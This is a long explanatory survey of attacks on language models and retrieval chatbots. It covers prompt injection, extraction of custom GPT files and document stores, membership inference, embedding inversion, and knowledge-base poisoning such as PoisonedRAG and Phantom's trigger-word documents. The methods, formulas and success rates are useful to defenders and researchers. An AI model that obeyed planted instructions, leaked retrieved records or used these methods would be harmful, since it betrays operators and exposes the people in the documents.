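In 2022 Willison hoped that language models would similarly take instructions in one input and data in another. An OpenAI model already had separate fields, but it still followed commands in the data field. By April 2023 he had concluded that this separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with current designs.

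In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that comparing the two attacks leads engineers to expect an equally complete fix for prompt injection. A parameterised query can stop data from being run as instructions because a database handles the two differently, but a language model only predicts the next token and makes no such distinction.

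He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but he argues that they cannot fully repair a language model and should limit the damage instead. For example, he recommends that a model reading an outsider's text should have only that outsider's privileges. Under this rule, the chatbot that reads Northfield's brochure could still compare suppliers but not place an order.

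Willison (2025) argues that a defence that stops 99% of prompt injection attacks is not good enough. He rejects the claim that no security fix is perfect, because parameterised queries fully prevent SQL injection when programmers use them correctly. If each hostile email had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

The NCSC's argument applies to current models. Pant and colleagues list three other designs to which their negative result does not apply: separate networks for trusted and untrusted text, hard limits on which tokens can influence which, and an outside program that controls what the model may do. An outside program could block an order to Northfield, but it could not easily check whether the ranking was fair.

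*Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes a defence closer to a parameterised query, in which software attaches a "do not execute" signal to every token of retrieved text. But the model has to learn to follow the signal, and the defence was tested only against attacks that predate it.

### False facts, one-sided facts and instructions

Northfield could influence the recommendation without giving any instructions. It could lie about its prices, or publish only its best customer reviews. These call for different remedies:

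| What the brochure contains | How it affects the answer | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A false price | The model repeats it as fact | Check it against an independent source, then correct or remove the document |
| True but one-sided reviews | The model weighs a skewed selection | Retrieve rival accounts and tell the buyer who wrote each one |
| A request to recommend Northfield | The model may treat it as part of its task | Stop retrieved text from directing the model, and limit what the model can do |

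A filter that caught every instruction would miss the false price, and a perfect fact-checker would miss the request, which makes no factual claim. Neither would flag the reviews. Xu and colleagues make the related point that detecting injected prompts can reduce harm once text reaches the model but does not by itself prevent poisoning.

Some passages fall between these categories. For *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a revised supplier agreement. One version says that company policy has already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. The claim about policy is a statement of fact, but it has the same effect as an order if the assistant believes it.

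Two filters from Meta, given only the emails, could not reliably distinguish the versions. They scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is unsurprising, because the claim is improper only if the user never gave that authority, and the filters had no information about what the user had authorised.

### The first benchmark

The early demonstrations did not establish how often these attacks worked. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a standard test, BIPIA. It covers five tasks: answering questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, and summarising news. The researchers wrote 250 attacker goals, from inserting advertisements to damaging a user's files, and kept half for training defences. They placed the attacker's instructions at the beginning, middle or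 end of a document.

All 25 models tested were vulnerable. The average attack success rate was 12%, but GPT-4 followed the planted instructions 31% of the time and GPT-3.5-turbo 26%. Attacks worked best when the instructions were at the end of a document. They also worked better in summarising than in the other text tasks, possibly because no user question followed the document. Instructions related to the user's task succeeded more often than irrelevant ones, which suggests that a request like Northfield's is more likely to work than an obvious change of subject.

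These figures are out of date because they describe models from 2023 and earlier and attacks that did not adapt to the model. BIPIA's most lasting contribution was the finding that, on the text tasks, models that people rated more highly were also more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.66.

### Whether better models will learn the difference

One explanation for that correlation is that a model that is good at following instructions is also good at following an attacker's. It can act on a subtle hint or a long series of steps that a weaker model would miss or get wrong. *Silent Egress* (2026) argues that a model that followed instructions perfectly would carry out planted ones exactly as written, but the paper tested only a small model and did not check this claim on larger ones.

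A better model may also follow the operator's instructions more closely, which the argument leaves out. Yi and colleagues told GPT-4 to ignore commands in documents, and also either gave it examples or moved the document to an earlier turn of the conversation. The attacks' success rate fell from 29% to 1% or less on code questions, but only from 28% to between 24% and 26% on questions about web pages, which are longer.

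In later tests, attack success did not rise or fall steadily with model capability. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, 12.6% with the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% with the small GPT-5-Nano. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports a public competition to attack 13 models, found that model family and training method mattered more than raw capability. Training evidently helps, but it would be enough on its own only if several conditions held.

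The model would have to recognise where a command came from, even when an attacker imitates the user. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found some of the necessary information inside two small models. A classifier could tell from a model's internal state whether the user wanted a command carried out or only summarised, scoring about 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing. It could do so even when quotation marks were no longer a reliable clue. But the test did not include text imitating a user, and such text confused the models that Ye and colleagues studied.

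The model's behaviour would also have to depend on this recognition. Yu and colleagues altered the internal signal in one model to see whether its choice of tool changed. Altering it at layers 8 to 16 never changed the choice, but altering it at layers 18 to 22 did so in 82% to 98% of cases. A distinction that researchers can detect at one layer may therefore have little effect on the model's decision there.

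The learned rule would then have to hold for every wording, language and encoding that an attacker might try. Pant and colleagues prove that finite training cannot guarantee this while trusted and untrusted text share one processing path. Their proof does not establish how often a well-trained model would fail. *SecPO* (2026), a training method, assumes that trusted and untrusted text arrive with reliable labels, and its developers expect that stronger attacks may still defeat it.

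Finally, the context would have to contain enough information to judge the request. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the assistant cannot check the claim, an honest request and a fraudulent one look identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian show that any policy must then treat them alike. If the assistant pays with probability *p*, it pays a fraudster with probability *p* and refuses an honest colleague with probability 1 − *p*, so reducing one error increases the other.

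They also tested how far an attacker could exploit such claims, using a model to write and revise emails to an assistant that had no permission to reply. With up to 45 attempts per scenario, the attacking model got a reply in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by inventing an earlier message from the user. Unrevised emails succeeded less than 1% of the time. The assistant cannot learn from more training whether the user really sent such a message, so it has to check some other way, for example by asking the user or verifying a digital signature.

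## From late 2023: custom chatbots that reveal their documents

An attacker can use planted text to make an assistant send documents out, but can often get them just by asking the chatbot questions. Zeng and colleagues showed this in early 2024 on test systems built from emails and medical conversations. By then, the same weakness had already appeared in a public product. Many of its builders had no training in security.

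### Custom GPTs

In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers can adapt without writing code. The builder writes instructions, attaches up to 20 files and chooses tools such as Code Interpreter, which runs small programs. The builder can then publish the GPT for others to use. According to *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), people had reportedly created three million GPTs by January 2024.

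Users soon noticed that anyone could get the files attached to some GPTs just by asking. The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023) reported the problem on 10 November. Four days later, OpenAI had still not told the outlet whether this was a bug or a feature, but it now warned builders on the upload page that conversations might include file contents and that people could download the files if Code Interpreter was on.

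*Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, from Northwestern University, then showed that the problem was widespread. It found that users could extract both the builder's instructions and the uploaded files. InfoQ's *Custom GPTs from OpenAI May Leak Sensitive Information* reported the finding to software developers in January 2024, as OpenAI was opening a store for GPTs.

Builders understandably missed this risk. When a teacher attaches an answer key to a homework helper, any student's question can bring part of the key into the context, and nothing there reliably stops the model from repeating it. The teacher may think of the key only as background material for the chatbot.

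### Measuring how much text comes out

*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the leak on ten models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, all with weights that anyone can download. The document store held 1,165 Wikipedia articles, new enough that the models had probably not seen them in training. The researchers sent 230 questions, each with a request to copy out the text that came before it in the context. That text included the retrieved passages, so a model that obeyed repeated them.

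They scored the replies with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of one text's word sequence appears in another, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 2's chat models scored 80 with 7 billion parameters, 84 with 13 billion and 90 with 70 billion. The highest score was 99, from Qwen1.5 with 72 billion.

The researchers concluded that larger models are more vulnerable. The Llama series is the best evidence for this because its models differ mainly in size, but it provides only three data points. The pattern is less regular across families. SOLAR, with 10.7 billion parameters, scored 46, far below both 7-billion-parameter models. Training to follow instructions had a much larger effect than size, raising the score by an average of 66 points in the four models that the researchers tested with and without it.

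Custom GPTs refused the same simple request or returned nothing. The researchers then wrote a request that referred to the GPTs' own file-search tool and tried it on 25 GPTs in fields such as law, finance and medicine. All 25 leaked text from their files, 17 on the first query and the other eight on the second. Each query produced about 750 words.

They also tried to recover entire document stores, using 100 questions that the GPT itself had generated. They recovered 41.73% of the 77,000-word first Harry Potter book from a GPT holding the novels, and 3.22% of their 1,569,000-word Wikipedia collection from a GPT they had built on it.

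The second attack recovered a lower percentage of the text it targeted, but it produced more words, about 50,500 compared with about 32,100 from the novel. A low percentage may therefore mean only that the document store is large, not that the attack failed.

### Leaks outside the conversation

Shen and colleagues examined the data passing between a user's browser and OpenAI's servers, not just the chatbots' replies. They collected the public descriptions of 651,022 GPTs in July 2024 and found that 24% had files attached. They then held short conversations with 1,466 GPTs and recorded the traffic.

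When a conversation began, the server sent the browser the titles, types and sizes of the attached files. The file-search tool often sent their text as well, although the web page did not display it. This exposed the contents of 55% of the files in the GPTs tested. A blank message was enough to produce this traffic. Training the model to refuse would not have fixed the leak, because the server was sending data that the browser did not need.

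Code Interpreter exposed the original files. OpenAI's software let a GPT's builder download them and blocked everyone else, but the block did not extend to a copy made by the chatbot. Shen and colleagues tested 450 randomly chosen GPTs with files:

| Code Interpreter | GPTs tested | GPTs that gave up original files |
|---|---|---|
| On | 296 | 284 |
| Off | 154 | 0 |

They estimated that nearly 80,000 GPTs were at risk, with about 389,000 files between them. They reported this to OpenAI, which acknowledged it.

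These downloads are stronger evidence than a chatbot's own list of its files, which it may have made up. When the researchers asked GPTs to list their files and compared the answers with the recorded traffic, accuracy was 84% with Code Interpreter on and 65% with it off. Some GPTs left files out, and others named files that did not exist.

### From direct requests to ordinary questions

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, divide a typical extraction query into information that steers the search towards some of the stored documents and a command to reproduce whatever the search finds. An attacker who wants more than a few passages has to keep changing the first part so that each query retrieves documents the earlier ones missed. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) describes a program that does this automatically,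 using a freely available language model to write the queries.

These attacks are fairly easy to catch because ordinary users rarely tell a chatbot to repeat its context. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) therefore left out that command in *Silent Leaks*. In their Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack (IKEA), the attacker asks questions that a normal user might ask and collects the answers.

The program starts from the chatbot's publicly known subject, such as health, lists related concepts, and asks about one of them. If the chatbot has no useful answer, the program avoids similar concepts in future. If the answer is informative, the program picks a new concept that is close to the answer but far from the question. It continues until the answers start to repeat, then begins again elsewhere.

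Wang and colleagues compared IKEA with two older attacks, RAG-Thief and DGEA, which use explicit commands or jailbreaks. Each attack had 256 questions. These are the results on a store of doctor-patient conversations:

| Attack | Efficiency without defences | Efficiency with defences against hostile questions | Word overlap with the documents, without defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Thief | 0.29 | 0 | 0.53 |
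| DGEA | 0.41 | 0 | 0.96 |
| IKEA | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.28 |

Efficiency has a particular meaning here:

efficiency = (different documents extracted) / (questions asked × documents retrieved per question)

A score of 0.87 means that IKEA wasted few searches, not that it extracted 87% of the stored documents. The full dataset has about 112,000 conversations, and 256 questions that each retrieved at most 16 documents could reach no more than 4,096 of them, or less than 4%.

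The overlap figures show that IKEA, which avoids commands, mostly gets paraphrases, whereas DGEA gets nearly exact text. Paraphrases can still help a thief build a rival chatbot. Wang and colleagues built one from 512 answers about Pokémon, and it got 43% of multiple-choice questions right, while copies built with the older attacks scored zero. In a separate test with the same defences on, the original chatbot got 92% right, so the copy was a poor substitute.

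IKEA bases its next question mainly on recent answers, so it can keep returning to the same few topics. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with RAGCrawler, a program that maps everything the chatbot has revealed. Suppose a technical-support chatbot has described three faults but given the repair for only two. The map shows that the third repair is missing, so RAGCrawler sends a question about it.

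They measured the result as coverage:

coverage = (documents retrieved at least once) / (documents in the store)

After 1,000 questions, RAGCrawler averaged 66.8% coverage across four collections and four models, compared with 46.1% for IKEA and 9.6% for RAG-Thief. A language model checking for hostile intent flagged only 1.07% of RAGCrawler's questions. Some operators use software to rewrite each question before the search, partly to remove hostile wording. In tests with a Llama model, this raised RAGCrawler's coverage from 69% to 74%, because the clearer questions brought up more varied documents. Running the attacker's own model cost at most $0.53 per collection, on top of any fee for using the chatbot.

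Coverage can overstate the theft because it counts every document the retriever selects, even if little of the document's text reaches the answer. The stores were also samples of 1,000 documents, and each question retrieved ten. The same 1,000 questions could reach at most 10,000 documents, or 1% of a store with a million. *SNAPRAG* (2026) measures word-for-word extraction separately from coverage, and reports that RAGCrawler scores well on coverage but poorly on extraction. SNAPRAG's own attack did best on both, again with 1,000 queries and 1,000 documents.

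Differences in set-up can also change which attack looks strongest. Qi, Sahu and colleagues ran six attacks under the same conditions and measured the share of search results that were new documents from the target collection. Without defences, DGEA scored 60.9% and IKEA 24.5%, reversing the ranking that Wang and colleagues had found. When the retriever discarded passages that were not similar enough to the question, DGEA fell to 24.0% and IKEA rose to 31.3%. In this comparison, IKEA's advantage is in getting past defences, so an operator with none has more to fear from cruder attacks.

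It is hard to tell when ordinary questioning becomes theft. Each of IKEA's questions might be one that the chatbot is meant to answer, so the purpose is apparent only from the whole series. This may not matter at all for a shop's help pages, but it matters a great deal if customers pay for access to the collection or if a single accurate answer can reveal something private.

### Finding out whether a document is there

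A chatbot that never repeats text from its documents can still reveal that a particular document is in its store. If an addiction clinic runs a chatbot on its patients' records, someone who finds out that a neighbour's record is in the store learns that the neighbour is a patient. Similarly, if a law firm's chatbot uses the files of a fraud investigation, the presence of an employee's statement shows that the employee spoke to the investigators.

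*Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) describes the simplest membership inference attack, in which the attacker sends the chatbot the text of a target document and asks whether it appears in the context. If the document is in the database, the retriever is likely to select it because the query contains its text. The model then answers yes or no.

*Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) describes a less direct test. The attacker hides some of the document's words and asks the chatbot to fill them in. If the chatbot gets more than a chosen share right, the attacker concludes that it probably had access to the original.

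An operator can learn to recognise both of these unusual requests. In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and Suri (2025) instead used 30 naturally worded questions that the chatbot should be able to answer only if it has the target document. Simple detectors flagged earlier attacks up to 76 times as often as this one. Testing for one document cost less than two cents.

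All three methods require a copy of the document or detailed knowledge of its contents. This rules out many strangers, but not a former partner who has kept a medical letter. Authors can also use these methods to check whether a company has put their book in its chatbot.

Researchers often summarise such a test by its advantage:

advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of documents in the store that the test labels as present. The false-positive rate is the share of documents outside the store that it labels as present. If a test labels as present 80% of the documents in the store and 20% of those outside it, its advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1.

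How far an attacker can trust a positive result also depends on how likely the document was to be there in the first place. A test of this quality is much better for confirming a suspicion about one person than for finding patients in a large group. Suppose an attacker tests the records of 1,000 people, ten of whom are patients at the clinic. The test should correctly identify eight patients and wrongly flag 198 of the other 990 people, so fewer than 4% of those flagged are patients. But if the attacker already thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular neighbour is a patient, a positive result raises that to 80%.

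For this reason, it helps to know how many documents a test finds when its false-positive rate is only 1%, which would mean wrongly flagging about ten of the 990 people. By this stricter measure, Naseh and colleagues' attack had roughly twice the true-positive rate of earlier attacks.

### Rebuilding text from embeddings

In embedding inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct text from its stored embeddings, without questioning the chatbot. The attacker might obtain the embeddings by, for example, breaking into the vector database that stores and searches them. Many operators have assumed that the text can't be recovered because an embedding is only a list of numbers. Some keep embeddings instead of the original text to reduce the amount of personal data they hold.

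Early attacks recovered some of a text's words but not their order, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called Vec2Text that recovered whole texts. One model first guesses the text from its embedding. The software then computes the guess's embedding and compares it with the stolen one. A second model uses the difference to correct the guess, and the process repeats.

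In the strongest setting, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. It also recovered full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Morris and colleagues concluded that embeddings need the same precautions as the raw text.

The method works because an embedding contains a lot of detail. In the holiday example, each passage had only two numbers, and many sentences could share the same pair. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers by default, and few short texts will match all of them closely.

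Vec2Text needs separate training for each embedding model it attacks. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) removed that requirement with a method that works on any text embedding and recovers the main meaning of the text. The attacker must still be able to run the embedding model on new text.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested Vec2Text on two commercial embedding models and an older open one. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors. They then tried to recover texts of 60 to 80 characters, and ignored differences in capital letters and surrounding spaces:

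| Embedding model | General instructions recovered exactly | Health-related instructions recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base (open) | 11.1% | 14.8% |

These rates are lower than 92%, but the texts and settings were different, so the difference does not show that newer embeddings are safer. The health-related texts were requests that people might type to a chatbot, not patient records, and their repetitive wording may have made them easier to recover. Many of the inexact reconstructions were close in meaning to the original texts. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the reconstructions kept names or numbers, which would matter most in a medical record.

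Length is another limitation, since 60 to 80 characters is a short sentence and a passage in OpenAI's file search holds up to 800 tokens by default. The results are therefore most worrying for stores of short texts, such as chat messages or form entries, and do not show that an attacker could rebuild a full page of a contract.

A stolen vector database can still reveal information about named people. A thief who suspects that it contains a particular statement about someone can compute the embedding of that statement and look for a close match, without inverting any embeddings. The thief may also be able to read the original text directly, because the chatbot needs it to answer questions and operators often store it in the same database. An operator who deletes a document for privacy reasons should also delete its embeddings, or some of the text may remain recoverable.

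### Different losses for operators and for people in the documents

Bodea and colleagues distinguish confidential information, such as a company's internal project plans, from private information, such as a person's medical history. The same leak can expose both, but the people harmed are different.

An operator mainly loses material that cost money to collect or that rivals would like to have. The loss depends largely on how much of the store leaks, so coverage is a reasonable measure of it. Exact wording can matter too, especially if the operator sells or licenses the text.

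A single leaked passage can be enough to expose a patient. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that is asked about the common side effects of radiation therapy and includes a real patient's details in its answer. Coverage might be a tiny fraction of 1%, and the person asking might have meant no harm. Paraphrasing the passage would not protect the patient, because the answer would still reveal the diagnosis.

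The operator at least chose to build the chatbot, can inspect its logs and can switch it off. The patient may never have used it or known it existed, and will probably not hear about the leak unless the operator notices it and tells them. The patient also cannot change a leaked medical history the way they could change a leaked password.

The experiments showed that chatbots can leak records of this type, but did not measure how often such leaks harm real people. Researchers mostly used published datasets, including a well-known set of doctor-patient conversations, to avoid exposing anyone new.

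### Files that were never secret

Many of the documents behind chatbots are not worth stealing. Qi, Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that criminals would use their attack immediately, because many retrieval systems at the time drew on public sources such as Wikipedia. A shop loses nothing if somebody extracts the returns policy attached to its chatbot, because it wants customers to read the policy.

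The files that Shen and colleagues downloaded partly support this. They examined 566 PDFs and judged 365 (64%) to be potentially legitimate to share, including lecture slides, research papers and openly licensed works. They labelled 163 as infringing copyright and could not classify the other 38. File titles in their wider sample suggested that many builders had uploaded pictures made with OpenAI's image generator.

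But the researchers sorted files by copyright, which is a poor guide to secrecy. A pirated textbook infringes copyright even though anyone can buy the book, and the publisher bears the loss, not the person who attached it to a GPT. A GPT builder's own customer spreadsheet would raise no copyright problem but could do serious harm if it leaked. The PDFs also included internal documents from a listed company worth about $400 million, and training materials for certification exams that cost more than $2,000.

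## From 2024: changing answers by planting a few documents

Even a shop with no secrets in its document store has a problem if a stranger can change what its chatbot says about returns. Researchers studying this attack, called knowledge-base poisoning, mostly assumed that the attacker could add documents to the store, and measured how many it took to change an answer and how often the attack worked.

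*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The retriever must select it for the attacker's target question, and the model must then give the attacker's answer. In the holiday example, a passage that only repeats the employee's question would rank near the top, but it contains no number of days, so the model would take the figure from the real policy. A forged memo with a false figure might convince the model, but the retriever would find it only if its wording were close enough to the question.

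### Passages that match almost any question

The earliest of these studies dealt with the first condition alone. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) looked for a single passage that a retriever would return for many questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. They started from an ordinary passage and repeatedly replaced single tokens, each chosen to bring the passage's embedding closer, on average, to the embeddings of a large set of sample questions. The method requires access to the embedding model's internal calculations, and the finished text reads unnaturally.

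They added such passages to a store of 2.6 million and counted a success when at least one appeared among the top 20 results for a new question. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, further trained on search questions | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
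| DPR | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

The original Contriever was trained on unlabelled text, while the other three retrievers were trained on questions paired with relevant passages. Training on pairs evidently helped, but with 500 planted passages, under 0.02% of the store, every retriever in the main tests still failed on at least half of the questions.

The passages also worked in stores they were not written for. At least one of fifty passages optimised on general-knowledge questions reached the top 20 results for 94% of questions about a collection of financial documents. The passages rarely worked with other retrievers, though. Success was below 0.5% even between the two versions of Contriever, so the attacker has to know which embedding model the operator uses. BM25, a standard method of keyword search, never returned them.

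The method also needs many sample questions. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes that Zhong and colleagues assumed access to a complete training set of them. Getting a planted passage into the top 20 results is easier than getting it into the context of a chatbot that retrieves only five or ten passages.

Zhong and colleagues also tried once to make the passage carry a message. They fixed a false claim about the government at the start and optimised only the rest. One passage reached the top 20 results for 11.7% of questions. With ten passages, at least one reached the top 20 for 59.6%. The claim had nothing to do with most of the questions, so the attack resembles spam more than a targeted lie.

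### PoisonedRAG: a false answer to a known question

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker chooses a question and a false answer to it. The attacker can't see the document store or query the chatbot's model. Each planted passage has two parts, one that matches the question and one that asserts the false answer. GPT-4 wrote the second part in about 30 words, usually in one or two attempts.

Zou and colleagues took 100 factual questions from each of three collections and had Google's PaLM 2 answer them. They planted five passages for each question, and the retriever returned five passages each time. The model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, where the store held 2.7 million genuine texts. The rates for the other two collections were 99% and 91%.

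They also tried planting texts that met only one of the conditions, or met them less well:

| What the attacker planted (Natural Questions) | Share of the retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Passages made by Zhong and colleagues' method | 99% | 1% |
| Text optimised to control the model, ignoring the search | 0% | 2% |
| An instruction that includes the question | 73% | 62% |
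| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG | 96% | 97% |

In the first three rows, the attacker meets only one condition and gains little. In the fifth row, the false statement did fairly well without any text added for the search, because a passage about a subject tends to resemble questions about it. In HotpotQA, one of the other two collections, the retriever found almost all of these plain false statements and the attack succeeded every time, so an attacker would not have needed the extra text there.

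The 97% success rate came from tests with five passages planted and five retrieved, so the attacker had written nearly everything the model was given about the question. A correct answer would have been surprising. Success fell when the retriever returned more passages than the attacker had planted, since the rest were genuine. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) later limited PoisonedRAG to one planted passage out of five and found success rates of 44% to 67% on Natural Questions, depending on the model. These rates are well below 97% but still high for a single short text in a store of millions.

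The scoring also slightly overstated success because it counted any response that contained the attacker's answer. When the researchers read the responses themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%.

More elaborate systems resisted the attack somewhat better. Two designs that check whether retrieved passages are useful reduced its success rate on Natural Questions to 77% and 78%. The checks had limited effect because the planted passages are relevant to the question. An agent that searched in several steps gave the attacker's answer to 52% to 72% of questions. Rewording the questions before the search only reduced the success rate to 79% to 93%, so the attacker needs to predict what people will ask but not their exact wording.

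### Phantom: a document that waits for a word

Somebody who wants to damage a brand may not know what people will ask about it, only that their questions will probably include its name. Chaudhari and colleagues designed the *Phantom* attack for this case. The retriever selects the planted document whenever a question contains a chosen word or phrase, called the trigger, and doesn't select it otherwise. *Phantom* belongs to a broader type of attack, aimed at future questions that the attacker doesn't know or at documents the attacker has yet to discover. Xu and colleagues place 31 of their 64 attack papers in this category.

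Simply repeating the trigger in the document does not work. When Chaudhari and colleagues tried this with "Xbox", "Netflix" and "LeBron James", the retriever never placed the passage in its top five, because an embedding reflects the meaning of the whole text more than the presence of one word. They needed a text whose embedding is close to questions with the trigger and far from the same questions without it. They searched for one by minimising this quantity, called the retrieval loss:

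loss = mean over questions of [sim(document, question) − sim(document, question with trigger)]

Here "sim" is the similarity between two embeddings. Suppose the planted document scores 0.30 against a question about delivery times and 0.75 against the same question with "Amazon" added. The difference is 0.30 − 0.75 = −0.45. If it scores 0.40 and 0.60 on a second pair, the difference is −0.20, and the loss over both pairs is the mean, −0.325. A lower loss is better for the attacker because it means the trigger raises the document's similarity to the question by more.

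A low loss does not guarantee retrieval, however, because the document must also outscore genuine passages to reach the top five. Suppose the fifth-ranked genuine passage scores 0.70 for the question with "Amazon" and 0.50 without it. A planted document that scores 0.75 and 0.30 is retrieved only when the trigger is present, as intended. One that scores 0.50 and 0.05 has the same loss of −0.45 but is never retrieved. The researchers therefore also counted how often the retriever failed to return the document.

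Some words make poor triggers because adding them hardly changes a question's embedding. In a test of 198 words, the distance between the average embeddings of questions with and without a word predicted reasonably well whether the attack would work. An attacker can make this estimate without seeing the document store.

The finished passage has three parts:

- text that the search for a low loss has produced, which gets the passage retrieved when the trigger appears;
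- an optional second string, optimised to make the model begin its answer as the attacker wants, even if its safety training would normally stop it;
- a command stating what the model should do.

The third part relies on the model following instructions in retrieved text, as Greshake and colleagues had shown models do. *Phantom* is therefore both a poisoning attack and an indirect prompt injection, while PoisonedRAG plants only false information. The whole *Phantom* passage is short enough to fit in one of the pieces the software splits documents into, but an attacker cannot always count on this in practice. *Confundo* (2026) points out that real systems do not index documents word for word, and argues that existing attack methods therefore fail to capture the true risk.

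### What Phantom achieved

Chaudhari and colleagues ran their main tests on MS MARCO, a collection of more than eight million web passages with real search questions. For each trigger they used 25 questions that naturally contained it, and repeated every experiment three times. The retriever, Contriever, returned five passages to one of four open models with between 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. The attacker had full access to the retriever and, where the second string was needed, to the model.

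In one set of tests, the command told the model to be negative about Amazon, LeBron James or Xbox. It worked on 80% to 96% of questions, compared with 0% with no planted document. Two of the models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, followed the command without the second string. For the other two, that string raised the success rate by an average of about 38 percentage points.

These percentages measure control over the answer better than they measure persuasion. The researchers did not measure whether any of the answers changed people's opinions. Some answers attacked the brand at length, but others, especially from Llama-3-8B, said that the model hated the brand and then answered the question normally. A reader of those answers would probably conclude that the chatbot was broken, so a subtler command might do more damage.

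Threats and insults were harder to produce, as one would expect from models trained to avoid them. With "BMW" as the trigger, Vicuna-7B insulted the user in 52% of cases and Llama-3-8B made a death threat in 28%. Neither model did this without the second string.

The results for refusals look just as strong at first, at 67% to 100%, but some of the models often refused anyway:

| Model | "iPhone": without attack, with attack | "Netflix": without, with | "Spotify": without, with |
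|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 52%, 93% | 51%, 87% | 51%, 92% |
| Vicuna-7B | 13%, 88% | 33%, 97% | 16%, 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 49%, 80% | 57%, 85% | 57%, 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7%, 75% | 12%, 93% | 19%, 81% |

For Gemma-7B and "Spotify", the attack raised the refusal rate by only about nine percentage points from 57%, or two or three of the 25 questions in each run. The attack had a much clearer effect on Llama-3-8B, which normally answered.

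Contriever failed to return the planted document for at most 10.7% of the questions in these tests. That low rate depends heavily on the retriever. With two others, the failure rate varied with the trigger, from 6.7% to 62%. Zhong and colleagues also found Contriever the easiest retriever to fool with a single passage.

The researchers also tried the refusal command on two larger models whose weights they could not inspect, so they left out the second string. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 51% to 68% of the questions and GPT-4 refused 11% to 25%. They did not report how often either model refused without the attack, so the GPT-4 figures are especially hard to interpret.

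In another test, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B a tool for sending email and planted a command to send the retrieved text to an outside address. The model used the tool correctly in 64% of cases, although no user had asked it to send anything.

### The test on Chat with RTX

The researchers attacked a real product, Nvidia's Chat with RTX. They used Nvidia's default settings, which passed four documents to a version of Mistral 7B. They did not know which retriever the product used, so they prepared the planted document using the retriever Contriever and hoped it would also work on Chat with RTX.

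In the first test, the researchers added one file to the collection of gaming articles that came with the program. When they asked about Xbox, the program ranked the planted file first and gave hostile answers.

In the second, they replaced the articles with about 50,000 of the Enron emails and chose "credit" as the trigger. A question containing that word made the chatbot print the passages it had retrieved, including email text. When they asked for finance tips without using the word, the chatbot did not retrieve the planted file. They reported the attack to Nvidia.

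The researchers demonstrated individual cases here and gave no success rate. Passages made for one retriever rarely work on an unknown one. In their tests, a passage made for Contriever reached the top five 16% of the time with the further-trained version of Contriever, and never with DPR or ANCE. The attack may have worked on Chat with RTX because its retriever was similar to Contriever, or because the small collections contained few files that could outrank the planted one. The emails appeared only on their owner's screen, so an attacker would still have needed a way to obtain them.

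### Making a chatbot stop answering

An attacker may only want to stop a chatbot from answering. A restaurant owner with bad reviews, for example, might be satisfied if it said nothing about the restaurant. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this jamming. They argue that it is harder to notice than a false answer, because chatbots often say they lack information and a refusal contains no claim to fact-check.

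They counted a question as jammed only if the chatbot answered it before they planted the document and failed to answer it afterwards. Unlike *Phantom*'s refusal figures, this count excludes questions that the chatbot would have refused anyway.

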